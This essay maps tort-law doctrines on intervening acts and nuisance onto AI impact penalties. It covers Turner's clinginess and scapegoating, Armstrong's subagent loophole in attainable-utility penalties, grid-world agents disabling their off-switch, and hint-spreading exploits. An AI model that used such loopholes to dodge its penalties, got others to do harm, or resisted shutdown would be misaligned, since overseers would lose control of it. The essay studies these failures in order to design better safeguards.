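The strict view fails when the point of taking care is to stop other people from doing something. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a 1948 Court of Appeal case, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The theft was free, deliberate and informed, but the court held the decorator liable. People lock doors to keep thieves out, so a duty to lock the door would be pointless if a theft always released the decorator from liability.

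In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords applied the same reasoning to escaped prisoners. One night in 1962, seven trainees from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, escaped from a training exercise on an island in Poole Harbour. Their three officers had orders to keep them under control but had gone to bed. The trainees took a yacht, ran it into another, then boarded the second and damaged it further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before.

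The Home Office, which employed the officers, argued that nobody is responsible for the acts of an adult who is not their servant or acting on their behalf. Lord Reid answered that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness, since they knew or should have known what the trainees would probably do. In his view, a human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "something very likely to happen". A foreseeable possibility is not enough, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but winning is not a probable result of buying the ticket. If the act was likely, it does not matter whether it was innocent or criminal.

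American law puts less weight on likelihood. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, who he knows is very drunk. Duncan then runs over Petra, and no court would doubt that Owen was careless towards her. Section 34 limits Owen's liability to harms that result from the risks that made his conduct wrongful, much as section 29 does when nobody intervenes. The previous Restatement reached similar results in different words, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students. A crime did not relieve the first actor of liability if the likelihood of that crime was the reason the actor's conduct was negligent.

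An intervening act does not relieve the first actor of responsibility when the risk of that act made the conduct careless. This rule suits an agent better than Lord Reid's test, because some acts are worth guarding against even though they are unlikely. A laboratory locks up its dangerous viruses although hardly anyone would steal one. If an agent left the door open and a thief took a virus, the agent would still be responsible even though the theft was not "very likely", because the lock was there to prevent theft.

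Goldberg and Zipursky still think the Restatement goes too far. They argue that sections 19, 34 and 37 together create a general liability for negligently enabling other people's wrongs, and propose a framework they consider closer to what courts do.

### Vandals and squatters

The House of Lords' *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd; Maloco v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987) shows how reluctant courts are to make people guard against strangers. Littlewoods bought a disused cinema in Dunfermline at the end of May 1976, planning to replace it with a supermarket. Five weeks later, vandals started a fire in the cinema that damaged a café and billiard saloon, and damaged a church so badly that it had to be demolished. Some local people had noticed youngsters misbehaving at the cinema but had not told Littlewoods or the police.

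The neighbours lost. Lord Griffiths compared their argument to the story of the kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail, because it added one foreseeable possibility to another until a fire seemed probable. Only a 24-hour guard would probably have prevented this fire, and people do not post such guards at empty buildings. According to the case summary *Maloco v Littlewoods; Smith v Litlewoods*, Lord Goff said there was no general duty to prevent third parties from deliberately causing damage. Lord Mackay thought that the more unpredictable the behaviour, the more probable it had to be before a court could call the loss reasonably foreseeable.

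In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), the council had carelessly broken a water main, which undermined Mrs Lamb's house. Squatters moved into the empty house and did nearly £30,000 worth of damage. The trial judge held that this damage was too remote, and the Court of Appeal agreed, although its judges questioned Lord Reid's test.

| Case | What the defendant did | What someone else did | Was the risk of that act a reason to take care? | Defendant liable for it? |
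|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stansbie* | Left a door unlocked | Stole jewellery | Yes | Yes |
| *Dorset Yacht* | Left trainees unsupervised | Took and damaged boats | Yes | Yes, on the assumed facts |
| *Lamb* | Broke a water main | Squatted in the damaged house | No, the reason was water damage | No |
| *Littlewoods* | Left a cinema unguarded | Set it on fire | Not with what the owner knew | No |

### Clinginess and scapegoating

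The designer of an impact penalty has to make the same decision about other people's acts. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (Turner, 2018) argues that both obvious choices create bad incentives. An agent penalized for everything that follows from its presence has a reason to stop other people from doing things, a problem Turner calls clinginess. If the penalty covers only what the agent does itself, the agent has a reason to get others to do the damage, which researchers call scapegoating.

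Turner's formal argument involves a machine *M* and a human *H*, who can stand for everyone else. Each has a policy, written $\pi_M$ and $\pi_H$. Let $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of side effects that occur, immediately or later, if both follow their policies, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Turner's first version uses the initial inaction baseline, so the penalized effects are

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing).$$

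Suppose a robot vacuums a room, and the noise annoys a resident so much that he throws a cup at the wall. The cup would not have broken if the robot had stayed still, so the robot incurs a penalty. A robot that foresaw this could avoid the penalty by locking up either the resident or all the cups before it cleaned.

Turner's second version has the human behave in the baseline as if he had seen the machine carry out its policy. The resident then throws his cup both in the baseline and in reality, so the robot is no longer penalized for it. But this version fails when the human's act depends on something the machine has changed. Suppose the robot pushes a vase within the resident's reach and he decides to smash it. In the baseline he also swings at the vase, but it is still out of reach and he misses, so the robot is penalized for his decision.

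The third version compares the two worlds one step at a time. Let $\pi^{:t}$ mean following a policy for the first *t* steps and then doing nothing. The penalized effects can be written as

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) \cap \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \left[\text{effects}(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t}) - \text{effects}(\pi_H^{:t}, \pi_M^{:t-1})\right].$$

The robot pushes the vase at step 1, and the resident smashes it at step 2. For *t* = 1, the formula compares a world with the push to a world without it, but the robot and the resident both stop acting after that step, so nobody smashes the vase in either world. For *t* = 2, the push has already happened in both worlds, and the resident smashes the vase in both. The robot is therefore never penalized for the smash. The first term of the formula removes effects that never actually happen. Without it, a robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it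 would be penalized for the crash that would have followed if it had stopped halfway.

This removes the clinginess, but the robot also receives no penalty if it threatens the resident until he smashes the vase, because his act at step 2 again appears in both worlds. Turner found no way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it, unless the designer makes a value judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

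In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that penalizing an agent for human reactions to its actions would be so bad. The reader argued that keeping people from acting is itself a large effect, so the agent might just avoid influencing people unduly. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

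### Whether the legal rule escapes the dilemma

The legal rule requires the value judgment that Turner hoped to avoid. An agent following it would be penalized for harm done through another person only if the risk of that person's act was a good reason for the agent not to act. In the table, "everything" refers to Turner's first version and "own acts" to the third.

| What happens | Pays for everything | Pays for own acts | Legal rule |
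|---|---|---|---|
| The robot vacuums, and an annoyed adult throws a cup | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| The robot leaves a vase on a nursery floor, and a child breaks it | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| The robot bribes or threatens someone to break a vase | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays |

The legal rule removes most of the clinginess. Vacuuming is not careless merely because somebody might lose their temper, so the robot has no reason to hide the cups. Some clinginess remains after the robot has done something careless. If it has left the vase on the nursery floor, it can avoid the penalty by picking up the vase or by shutting the child out of the room. The designer has to make sure that shutting the child out scores worse than picking up the vase.

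Scapegoating is harder to remove. Threats are easy to handle because an act under threat isn't free, even by Hart and Honoré's standard. Someone who accepts a bribe acts freely, but tort law still holds the briber liable for procuring the wrong. Cooper (2017), in *Liability for Assisting Torts*, finds Australian law unsettled on how much further this liability goes. It may cover only people who share a common design with the wrongdoer or, as Cooper prefers, anyone who knowingly helps.

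An agent could still exploit any rule that ignores unlikely acts. Suppose it wants a rival's market stall gone and sends a hint to 1,000 people, each of whom has a 0.5% chance of wrecking the stall as a result. No single recipient is likely to act, so an agent that applied Lord Reid's test to each message separately would incur no penalty. But the chance that at least one recipient acts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

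The designer can close part of this gap by applying the test to the whole plan. Tort law also addresses it by holding people liable for harms they intend, even unlikely ones. An agent's designer can sometimes check for intention more directly than a court can, by running the agent's planner again on the assumption that nobody will act on the hints. If the agent no longer sends them, the wrecked stall was part of its plan. This check works only if the agent has a planner to run. An agent trained by trial and error might learn that hints lead to reward without representing why, just as a person can acquire a manipulative habit without noticing.

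### The attainable-utility penalty and the sub-agent

An agent can also build the other party. Stuart Armstrong discovered this loophole while studying attainable utility preservation, the penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, first defined the penalty. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The agent's reward is

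$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator compares acting with doing nothing for one step, so this is a stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues chose it partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. The denominator keeps the penalty on a similar scale in every situation. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal.

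Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent might bump into a person, and in another it might stop a pallet from reaching someone. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, although none described a side effect. The basic version failed a test in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because the one-step comparison missed the delayed effect of disabling it.

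*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot that earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button. Suppose the robot starts eight squares from the red button and each step multiplies the value of reaching it by 0.9. The robot's ability to press it is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes beside the red one, where that ability rises to 0.9. If gains in ability are penalized relative to an initial inaction baseline, the penalty at that point is about 0.47λ, ignoring the denominator, so the robot may take a long detour.

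Instead, the robot can stay at home and build a second robot that takes the short route. The builder is still eight squares from the red button, so its own ability has not changed and it receives no penalty. The builder avoids the penalty only if it can't control the second robot. If it could order the second robot to go south and press the red button, its own ability would rise with every step the second robot took.

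The stepwise baseline in the formula above is even easier to defeat. The builder programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and then pursue the builder's goal. The delay is long enough that switching the robot on doesn't affect the builder's best route to the red button, so the penalty is zero. From then on the builder does nothing, which a stepwise baseline never penalizes. Armstrong traces the problem to measuring impact by what the agent *could* do. An agent can always lower such a measure by restricting its own options, and a sub-agent lets it do so without giving up the results.

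Turner later suggested using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, arguing that the measure would then register any improvement in the agent's ability to do that task.

Tort law has dealt with delegation for centuries. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. The Home Office conceded that it would be vicariously liable for its officers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

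But employers are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, largely because they do not control how contractors work. A penalty that copied this rule would leave Armstrong's loophole open, since the robot avoids the penalty by giving up control. Courts make exceptions for some dangerous work, holding the employer liable even when a contractor does it.

The reasoning in *Dorset Yacht* is more useful here. The trainees were not the Home Office's servants, but the officers were at fault for losing control of them. A designer could likewise penalise an agent when it releases a machine, in proportion to the harm the machine is likely to do. This also avoids Armstrong's problem of identifying sub-agents. It is hard to define what separates a robot with fixed programming from a boulder rolling past the red button, which has no policy. If the penalty depends on the expected damage,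 the designer doesn't need to classify whatever causes it.

Such a penalty has to measure changes in the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities does, rather than changes in the agent's own abilities. It also has to treat machines and people differently. An agent should be penalized for everything done by a robot it built, but for a free adult's choices only when it was careless about them, since otherwise the clinginess would return.

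### How people divide causation among a user, an AI and a developer

Hart and Honoré wrote about human choices, and it isn't obvious whether people treat an AI system's choice the same way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this in five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants, and each of the others recruited about 160. Participants read a short story in which someone loses money because a human or an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how blameworthy it was and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

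The table gives average ratings for causing the loss from the second and third studies.

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells a human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells a human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

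When an AI chose the harmful means itself, participants treated its choice much as Hart and Honoré would treat a person's, and rated the user as the lesser cause. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as lacking autonomy, whereas a human can refuse.

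The fourth study added a developer. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants gave the developer high causal ratings in both stories. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. The language model scored 69, compared with 80 for the undivided system, and the tool scored 78. A penalty modelled on these judgments would therefore recreate Armstrong's loophole, because an agent could reduce its penalty by handing the last step to something else.

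All five studies asked people about stories of bank hacking, and people may decide differently as jurors. The studies are better evidence of whom the public will blame than of which harms an agent should count.

### Direct and facilitated harm in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has written a version of the intervening-act idea into the new constitution for its Claude models. The document, released in January 2026, describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

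The constitution lists factors for Claude to weigh when a request might lead to harm, such as how likely and severe the harm is. Another factor, similar to proximate cause, is whether Claude would contribute to the harm directly or be a more distant cause of it. Claude should hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. The constitution compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house. The locksmith who breaks in is more culpable, though both locksmiths may have done something wrong.

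Courts treat proximate cause as a requirement, but the constitution treats it as one consideration among several, so the severity of a harm can outweigh the fact that Claude would be only a distant cause of it. This makes the constitution more flexible than Lord Reid's test, but it gives no figure for how much less a harm should count when Claude facilitates it than when Claude causes it directly.

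### One answer given to millions of people

One objection to weighing facilitated harm case by case is that a misuse that is unlikely in any one conversation becomes almost certain across a very large number of them. A locksmith who teaches a few dozen students can get to know them, but an AI system may receive the same question from a million strangers, and if it answers one, it will usually answer the rest.

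Suppose a million people ask a question, and the answer is worth 1 point to each of them. One in 100,000 uses it to do 500,000 points of harm that they could not have done without it. Answering everyone brings 1 million points of benefit and, on average, 5 million points of harm.

| How the agent counts facilitated harm | Expected harm per answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores misuse unless it is very likely | 0 | Answer |
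| Counts it at a tenth of its size | 0.5 | Answer |
| Counts it in full | 5 | Refuse |

An agent that counts harm in full reaches the same decision whether it considers one conversation or a million. The number of users matters because it shows how much harm can result when an agent ignores small probabilities or discounts harm simply because another person does it.

A good reason to discount harm done through others is that an agent has little evidence about what strangers intend. If it were penalized in full for whatever they might do, it would have a reason to question and monitor its users, which is a form of clinginess. Other safeguards, such as the police, may also stop a person who means harm, but that should already lower the estimated probability of harm, and a further discount would count the same safeguards twice.

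The constitution partly accepts the objection. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the senders could do little harm with the help.

Judges have reasoned about policies in a similar way. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid discussed an open borstal with about 290 trainees and 172 escapes in a year. Anyone running it could be sure that some trainees would escape, and some would probably steal. But he thought the authorities had to weigh the neighbours' safety against the benefit of giving trainees freedom and responsibility, and should be liable only if their decision was unreasonable. In *Littlewoods*, Lord Griffiths pointed out that there were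 tens of thousands of similar empty buildings. Vandals will surely set fire to a few, but that does not justify a guard on every one.

A general policy should still give way to what the agent learns about a particular person. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* describes a concurring opinion by Justice Sotomayor in a copyright case against an internet provider. Under that opinion, a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, can be liable for aiding the shooting even if he does not want it to happen. But the record did not support finding the necessary intent in a company that merely supplied internet service to its customers. An agent that answers general questions about locks is in much the same position as the internet provider, until a user says he plans to break into a particular house.

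## Nuisance and which effects on others count

Even when an agent's effects are known, someone must decide which of them matter. In an impact penalty, the designer does this by choosing the deviation measure, *d*. Lindner and colleagues use a chemical plant to show the problem with a *d* that measures only the size of effects. An AI system runs the plant and earns reward in proportion to its output. Several reactions make the same product but leave different waste, and the penalty is proportional to the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle. The system therefore favours the reaction that releases the least waste by mass, even if that waste is poisonous and another reaction gives off only oxygen.

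Suppose either reaction earns 10 points a day. One releases 2 tonnes of toxic gas and scores 10 − 2λ, while the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen and scores 10 − 5λ. The toxic reaction scores higher at every λ between 0 and 5, and above 5 the plant shuts down. No value of λ makes the system prefer the oxygen reaction. The same penalty would also discourage useful side effects. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, Lindner and colleagues would want it to go ahead, but a penalty on all change gives it a reason not to.

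They conclude that the measure needs some notion of value but leave open where the designer should get it. Private nuisance is a possible source, because judges have spent centuries deciding which effects a neighbour may complain about, and a claim over oxygen, for example, would fail.

### Lost options, changed abilities and other people's goals

The best-known deviation measures share a form that Krakovna and colleagues wrote down:

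$$d = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(\text{baseline}) - V_x(\text{actual})\big).$$

Here *x* ranges over whatever the designer thinks might gain or lose value, $V_x$ measures that value, $w_x$ is a weight, and *f* turns each difference into a penalty.

In relative reachability, each *x* is a possible state of the world, and $V_x$ is how easily the agent could get there. All states have equal weight, and *f* ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to replace a cruder one, which depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Under the cruder measure, any irreversible act brought the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break ninety-nine more with no further penalty. They compared the two measures in a small simulated world where the agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route jammed the box in a corner permanently,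 while a slightly longer one left it movable. The agent could not restore the exact starting state after either push, so the cruder measure penalized both routes equally and the agent jammed the box. With relative reachability it took the longer route, as it did with attainable utility.

Relative reachability still values things oddly. Take a shelf of 100 vases, ignore everything else in the room, and count a state as fully reachable if the agent can get there at all. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and each breakage halves the number that remain reachable. Breaking *k* vases therefore gives

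$$d = 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

The first smashed vase adds 0.5 to the measure, the second adds 0.25, and the last ninety together add less than 0.001. An agent that has already smashed ten therefore has almost no reason to spare the rest, though their owner would surely want it to. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

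Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of goals and usually penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures, using the initial inaction baseline, on an agent that could disable its off-switch. The agent disabled the switch when the measures counted only losses, but left it alone when they counted all changes. Nuisance law doesn't help with gains in ability, because it concerns only losses to neighbours, and an agent can become much more powerful without disturbing any of them.

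Both measures describe what the agent itself could do afterwards. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues turned to other people's goals in *Be Considerate*. Their agent acts first, and others then carry on from the state *s* that it leaves behind. The agent has a set of guesses about what those others want. Each guess is a function *V* that gives how well someone could expect to do from a given state, and *P*(*V*) is its probability. In one version, the agent receives this extra reward when it finishes:

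$$\alpha \sum_V P(V)\, \min\{V(s),\, V(s_0)\}.$$

The starting state is $s_0$, and α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much others count. Because of the minimum, making someone worse off lowers the reward, but making them better off does not raise it. Other versions reward gains too, give each person a separate coefficient, or count only the person who ends up worst off. Another version covers people who work alongside the agent. If the agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it all shift, others who need it have to wait, and a considerate agent would weigh their delay against the trouble of returning it.

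This comes closest to nuisance, since people now take the place of states. But the designer still has to decide which of those people's losses deserve weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent might do harm and then just enough good to cancel it out. If a single *V* stands for a whole street, the harm and the good may even affect different households.

### Give and take between neighbours

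In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), a man who burned bricks on his land lost to a neighbour troubled by the fumes, even though he had chosen a proper place for the work. Baron Bramwell used the case to explain why most everyday annoyances are not nuisances. Acts such as burning weeds, emptying cesspools and making noise during house repairs are lawful if they are necessary for the ordinary use of land and "conveniently done", meaning done with proper consideration for the neighbours. Bramwell called this a rule of "give and take, live and let live", under which everyone puts up with small annoyances and benefits in return.

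The UK Supreme Court's *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023) turned his principle into a two-stage test. First, the interference must be substantial by the standards of an ordinary person and must affect the ordinary use of the claimant's land. Second, the defendant escapes liability if the activity was itself an ordinary use of land, "conveniently done", meaning done with proper consideration for the neighbours.

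The museum failed at the second stage. Between 500,000 and 600,000 people a year visited its viewing platform, and many photographed the flats opposite or waved at the people inside. The majority held that inviting the public to admire a view is not an ordinary use of land, even for an art museum in a built-up part of London. If it had been ordinary, the flat owners would have had to put up with whatever their glass walls exposed. The two dissenting judges preferred a general standard of reasonableness and would have let the trial judge's decision stand.

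Tenants in south London lost at the same stage in *Southwark v Tanner* (1999). Their council flats had no sound insulation, so they could hear their neighbours' televisions, babies and quarrels. The House of Lords accepted that this was a serious interference. But the neighbours were only living normally, and if that were a nuisance, each household would be committing one against the other. A writer for Oxford Law Blogs (2024) finds it surprising that an ordinary use can excuse even substantial interference.

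For an agent, the exemption solves part of the problem of the robot that stands still. The robot would be penalized for vacuuming at midnight, when it could easily have waited, but not for vacuuming at noon. But agents often do ordinary things on a very large scale. One person phoning a restaurant to ask about a table is ordinary, but ten thousand assistants phoning the same restaurant on one evening would make its phone line unusable. The museum lost for much the same reason, since anyone may glance out of a window, but half a million people doing it caused the trouble. A designer should therefore judge whether an activity is ordinary by its total volume as well as its kind.

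### The character of the neighbourhood

What counts as ordinary depends on the place. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a London confectioner had pounded ingredients in large mortars for more than twenty years. A doctor next door then built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, complained about the noise, and won. Lord Justice Thesiger said that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a fashionable address, might not be one in Bermondsey, which was then full of tanneries.

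The confectioner lost even though he had been there first. Lawyers describe a claimant like the doctor as "coming to the nuisance", and English judges do not accept this as a defence, though they have sometimes regretted it. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), a developer built houses beside an old village cricket ground, and balls began landing in the gardens. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane found for the homeowners with some reluctance, since the rule had stood for so long that the Court of Appeal could not alter it.

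An agent should follow this rule too. A warehouse robot that has run all night beside an empty plot has no right to continue once a family moves in, and its measure of harm should include the family from the day they arrive.

Local norms are useful to an agent because noise that is acceptable in a workshop would be intolerable in a library, but they can also make bad places worse. Suppose an agent choosing a site for a new depot is penalised if each neighbour's loss exceeds 3 in a quiet street or 8 in an industrial district, and the depot would cause each neighbour a loss of 6. The agent will always choose the industrial district, where it avoids the penalty. If the threshold there rises with the noise, the next depot can be even louder without a penalty.

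Two English cases limit this drift. In *St Helen's Smelting Co v Tipping* (1865), fumes from a copper works damaged the trees on a nearby estate, and the House of Lords held that the character of a district may excuse discomfort but not physical damage to property. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), which concerned a motor-racing stadium, Lord Neuberger held that defendants cannot count their own nuisance as part of the local character. A designer can copy both limits by applying the same physical-damage threshold everywhere and excluding the agent's own noise from the local average.

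Neither limit helps people in a district that other polluters have already spoiled. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a follow-up to *Be Considerate*, treats social norms as useful tools that an agent need not always obey. On that view, an agent could take the noise in Bermondsey as evidence of what residents have learned to expect and still choose the quieter machine.

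### Unusually sensitive neighbours

In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), a landlord's heated cellar dried out brown paper that his tenant stored on the floor above. The heat would not have harmed ordinary paper and did not bother the tenant's workers, so the tenant lost. Lord Robertson gave the reason in a 1902 case about a telegraph cable that picked up stray current from a tramway, saying that "a man cannot increase the liabilities of his neighbour" by putting his own property to special uses.

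This is consistent with the eggshell-skull rule, under which a careless person pays in full for an injury that a weak constitution made worse, because the two rules apply at different points. In nuisance, judges ignore unusual sensitivity when deciding whether the interference is serious enough to be a nuisance, but not when deciding which losses to protect against once it is. In *McKinnon Industries v Walker* (1951), fumes from a Canadian factory damaged a florist's plants. The company asked for orchids to be left out of the injunction because they are difficult to grow, and the Privy Council refused.

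A deviation measure can copy this. Let $h_i$ be neighbour *i*'s actual loss, $n_i$ the loss an ordinary person would suffer in the same position, and *T* the threshold. Then

$$d = \sum_i h_i \times \mathbf{1}[\,n_i > T\,],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the ordinary loss exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. With *T* = 5, fumes that would cost an ordinary gardener 6 and actually cost an orchid grower 40 add 40 to *d*. Warmth that would cost an ordinary tenant 1 and costs a paper merchant 40 adds nothing.

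The rule protects the agent's other users. Without it, anyone could veto whatever a considerate agent did by convincing it that the slightest noise caused them agony. But it seems wrong for an agent to ignore a loss of 40 that it knows about and could easily prevent.

The Court of Appeal considered such a loss in *Thomas v Nicholas* (2026). Two brothers bred falcons in Cornwall, next to land where a neighbour was building a barn. The neighbour knew that the birds are easily frightened in the breeding season, from March to May, and had once messaged one of the brothers promising to make no noise in March. In spring 2022, scaffolders on his land dropped metal poles, a digger broke up granite on the bedrock beneath the aviary, and another digger stood broken down for three days with its bucket raised in the birds' line of sight. Three falcons died. In 2025 the trial judge awarded the brothers'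 company £258,500. He accepted that building a barn is an ordinary use of farmland, but found that the neighbour had done it without proper consideration, because the work could have waited.

The neighbour argued on appeal that falcons were too delicate for the law of nuisance to protect. Lady Justice Whipple thought that an ordinary use of land can be sensitive in some respects. She relied partly on a Scottish case from 1940, in which a council's contractors blasted the foundations of a bridge near a silver fox farm and the terrified vixens killed their cubs. The judge in that case treated fox breeding as just another kind of stock breeding. The foxes' nervousness affected how much damage the blasting did, not what kind of risk it created. Whipple also observed that the landlord in *Robinson* and the tramway company had no idea that they might cause damage, whereas the defendants who lost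 had behaved much worse.

An exception seems sensible when an agent knows about an effect and can easily avoid it. A robot that knows about the falcons should count their full value when it decides *when* to drill, because waiting until June is only a small burden, but it need not do so when deciding whether the owner may have a barn at all.

### Harm as a means

An ordinary activity can become a nuisance if its purpose is to annoy. In *Hollywood Silver Fox Farm v Emmett* (1936), a landowner wanted to sell building plots and thought the fox farm next door would put buyers off. During the breeding season, he had guns fired on his own land, close to the pens. The court ordered him to stop and to pay damages because he had meant to harm the foxes. Given that intent, the court did not need to decide whether fox farming was an ordinary use of land.

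*Bradford Corporation v Pickles*, decided by the House of Lords in 1895, reached the opposite result. Pickles began draining his land, which reduced the flow to springs that supplied the city of Bradford. The city said he only wanted to force it to buy him out. The Lords held that his motive was irrelevant. Lawyers usually reconcile the cases by looking at what each claimant had a right to. Bradford had no right to water seeping under someone else's land before it reached the springs, while the fox farm had a right to be free from unreasonable noise. Whether a noise is unreasonable depends partly on why it was made.

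Most deviation measures compare only states of the world, so they give the same result for shots fired at rabbits and shots fired to frighten foxes. A designer who wants to treat them differently has to look at the agent's plan, and can use the planner check from the market-stall example. If the agent would not fire the shots if the foxes were deaf, it fires them to frighten the foxes, and the designer can lower the threshold *T* to zero for that harm.

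*Pickles* is a poor model for agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a neighbouring plot cheaply, and the assistant finds a lawful way to make the owner's life miserable until she sells. Few people would want the assistant to use it. The assistant's use of her distress as a bargaining tool matters more here than her legal rights.

### Losses that the law ignores

People suffer many losses that no court will compensate. Lawyers call this *damnum sine injuria*, or loss without legal injury. In England, a landowner may generally build whatever they like, however much it spoils the view next door, unless they have agreed otherwise or the neighbour has acquired a right to light. In *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997), a new tower in London blocked television reception for hundreds of homes, and the House of Lords held that this was not a nuisance.

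Trade lost to a rival is the other standard example. A baker has no claim against a better bakery that opens across the road. In *Victoria Park Racing v Taylor* (1937), a radio station broadcast commentary on horse races from a platform on land beside the racecourse. Some people stayed home to listen instead of buying tickets, but the High Court of Australia rejected the racecourse's claim.

A considerate agent has no such built-in exemption. Suppose someone asks it to help open the second bakery. The old baker will lose 30 points, the customers will gain 25 from cheaper and better bread, and the new owner will gain 20. If the agent counts other people's losses but not their gains, it sees only a loss of 30 and advises against the plan, as it would against almost any new business. If it also counts gains, the total is +15 and it goes ahead. But an agent that looks only at totals might also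 set fire to the old bakery if the others gained enough from it.

Entitlements avoid both mistakes. The old baker is entitled not to have the bakery burned down, but not to keep the customers. In the general formula, the designer would give losses from fire a weight of 1 and losses from fair competition a weight of 0. A single caring coefficient for each person does not allow this, because the weights have to depend on the kind of interest as well as the person.

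A designer cannot just copy the law's list of exclusions, though. Nuisance law can exclude blocked views partly because planning authorities decide what people may build, and lost trade partly because competition law deals with the worst abuses. An agent that copied only the exclusions would have neither safeguard.

Private nuisance also protects too few interests, because it covers only interests in land. The judges in *Hunter* held that someone who merely lives in a house, such as the owner's child or a lodger, cannot sue, but an agent should count the child's lost sleep. Nuisance law would also not cover an AI office assistant that sends a colleague 500 messages in an afternoon, since this interferes with nobody's land. A designer can treat an inbox, a calendar or a shared folder as something like land, with an owner who is entitled to use it in peace. Judges have not worked out how much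 interference with an inbox is too much, so the designer would have to find thresholds elsewhere.

### Weighing harm against usefulness

American courts often apply a broader test from section 826 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which an intentional interference is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the utility of the conduct. Section 827 lists factors that determine gravity, including the extent of the harm, the social value of the use it disrupts and how hard it would be for the victim to avoid. Under section 828, utility depends on the social value of the conduct, its suitability to the locality and whether the defendant could practicably have prevented the harm.

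Section 826 has a second branch, under which serious harm is unreasonable even if the conduct is very useful, as long as the defendant could afford to compensate everyone affected and continue the conduct. Some courts reject this branch. According to Lexplug's summary of *Carpenter v. The Double R Cattle Company, Inc*, a dispute between homeowners and a cattle feedlot, the Supreme Court of Idaho did so and required courts to weigh utility against harm, taking the community's interests into account.

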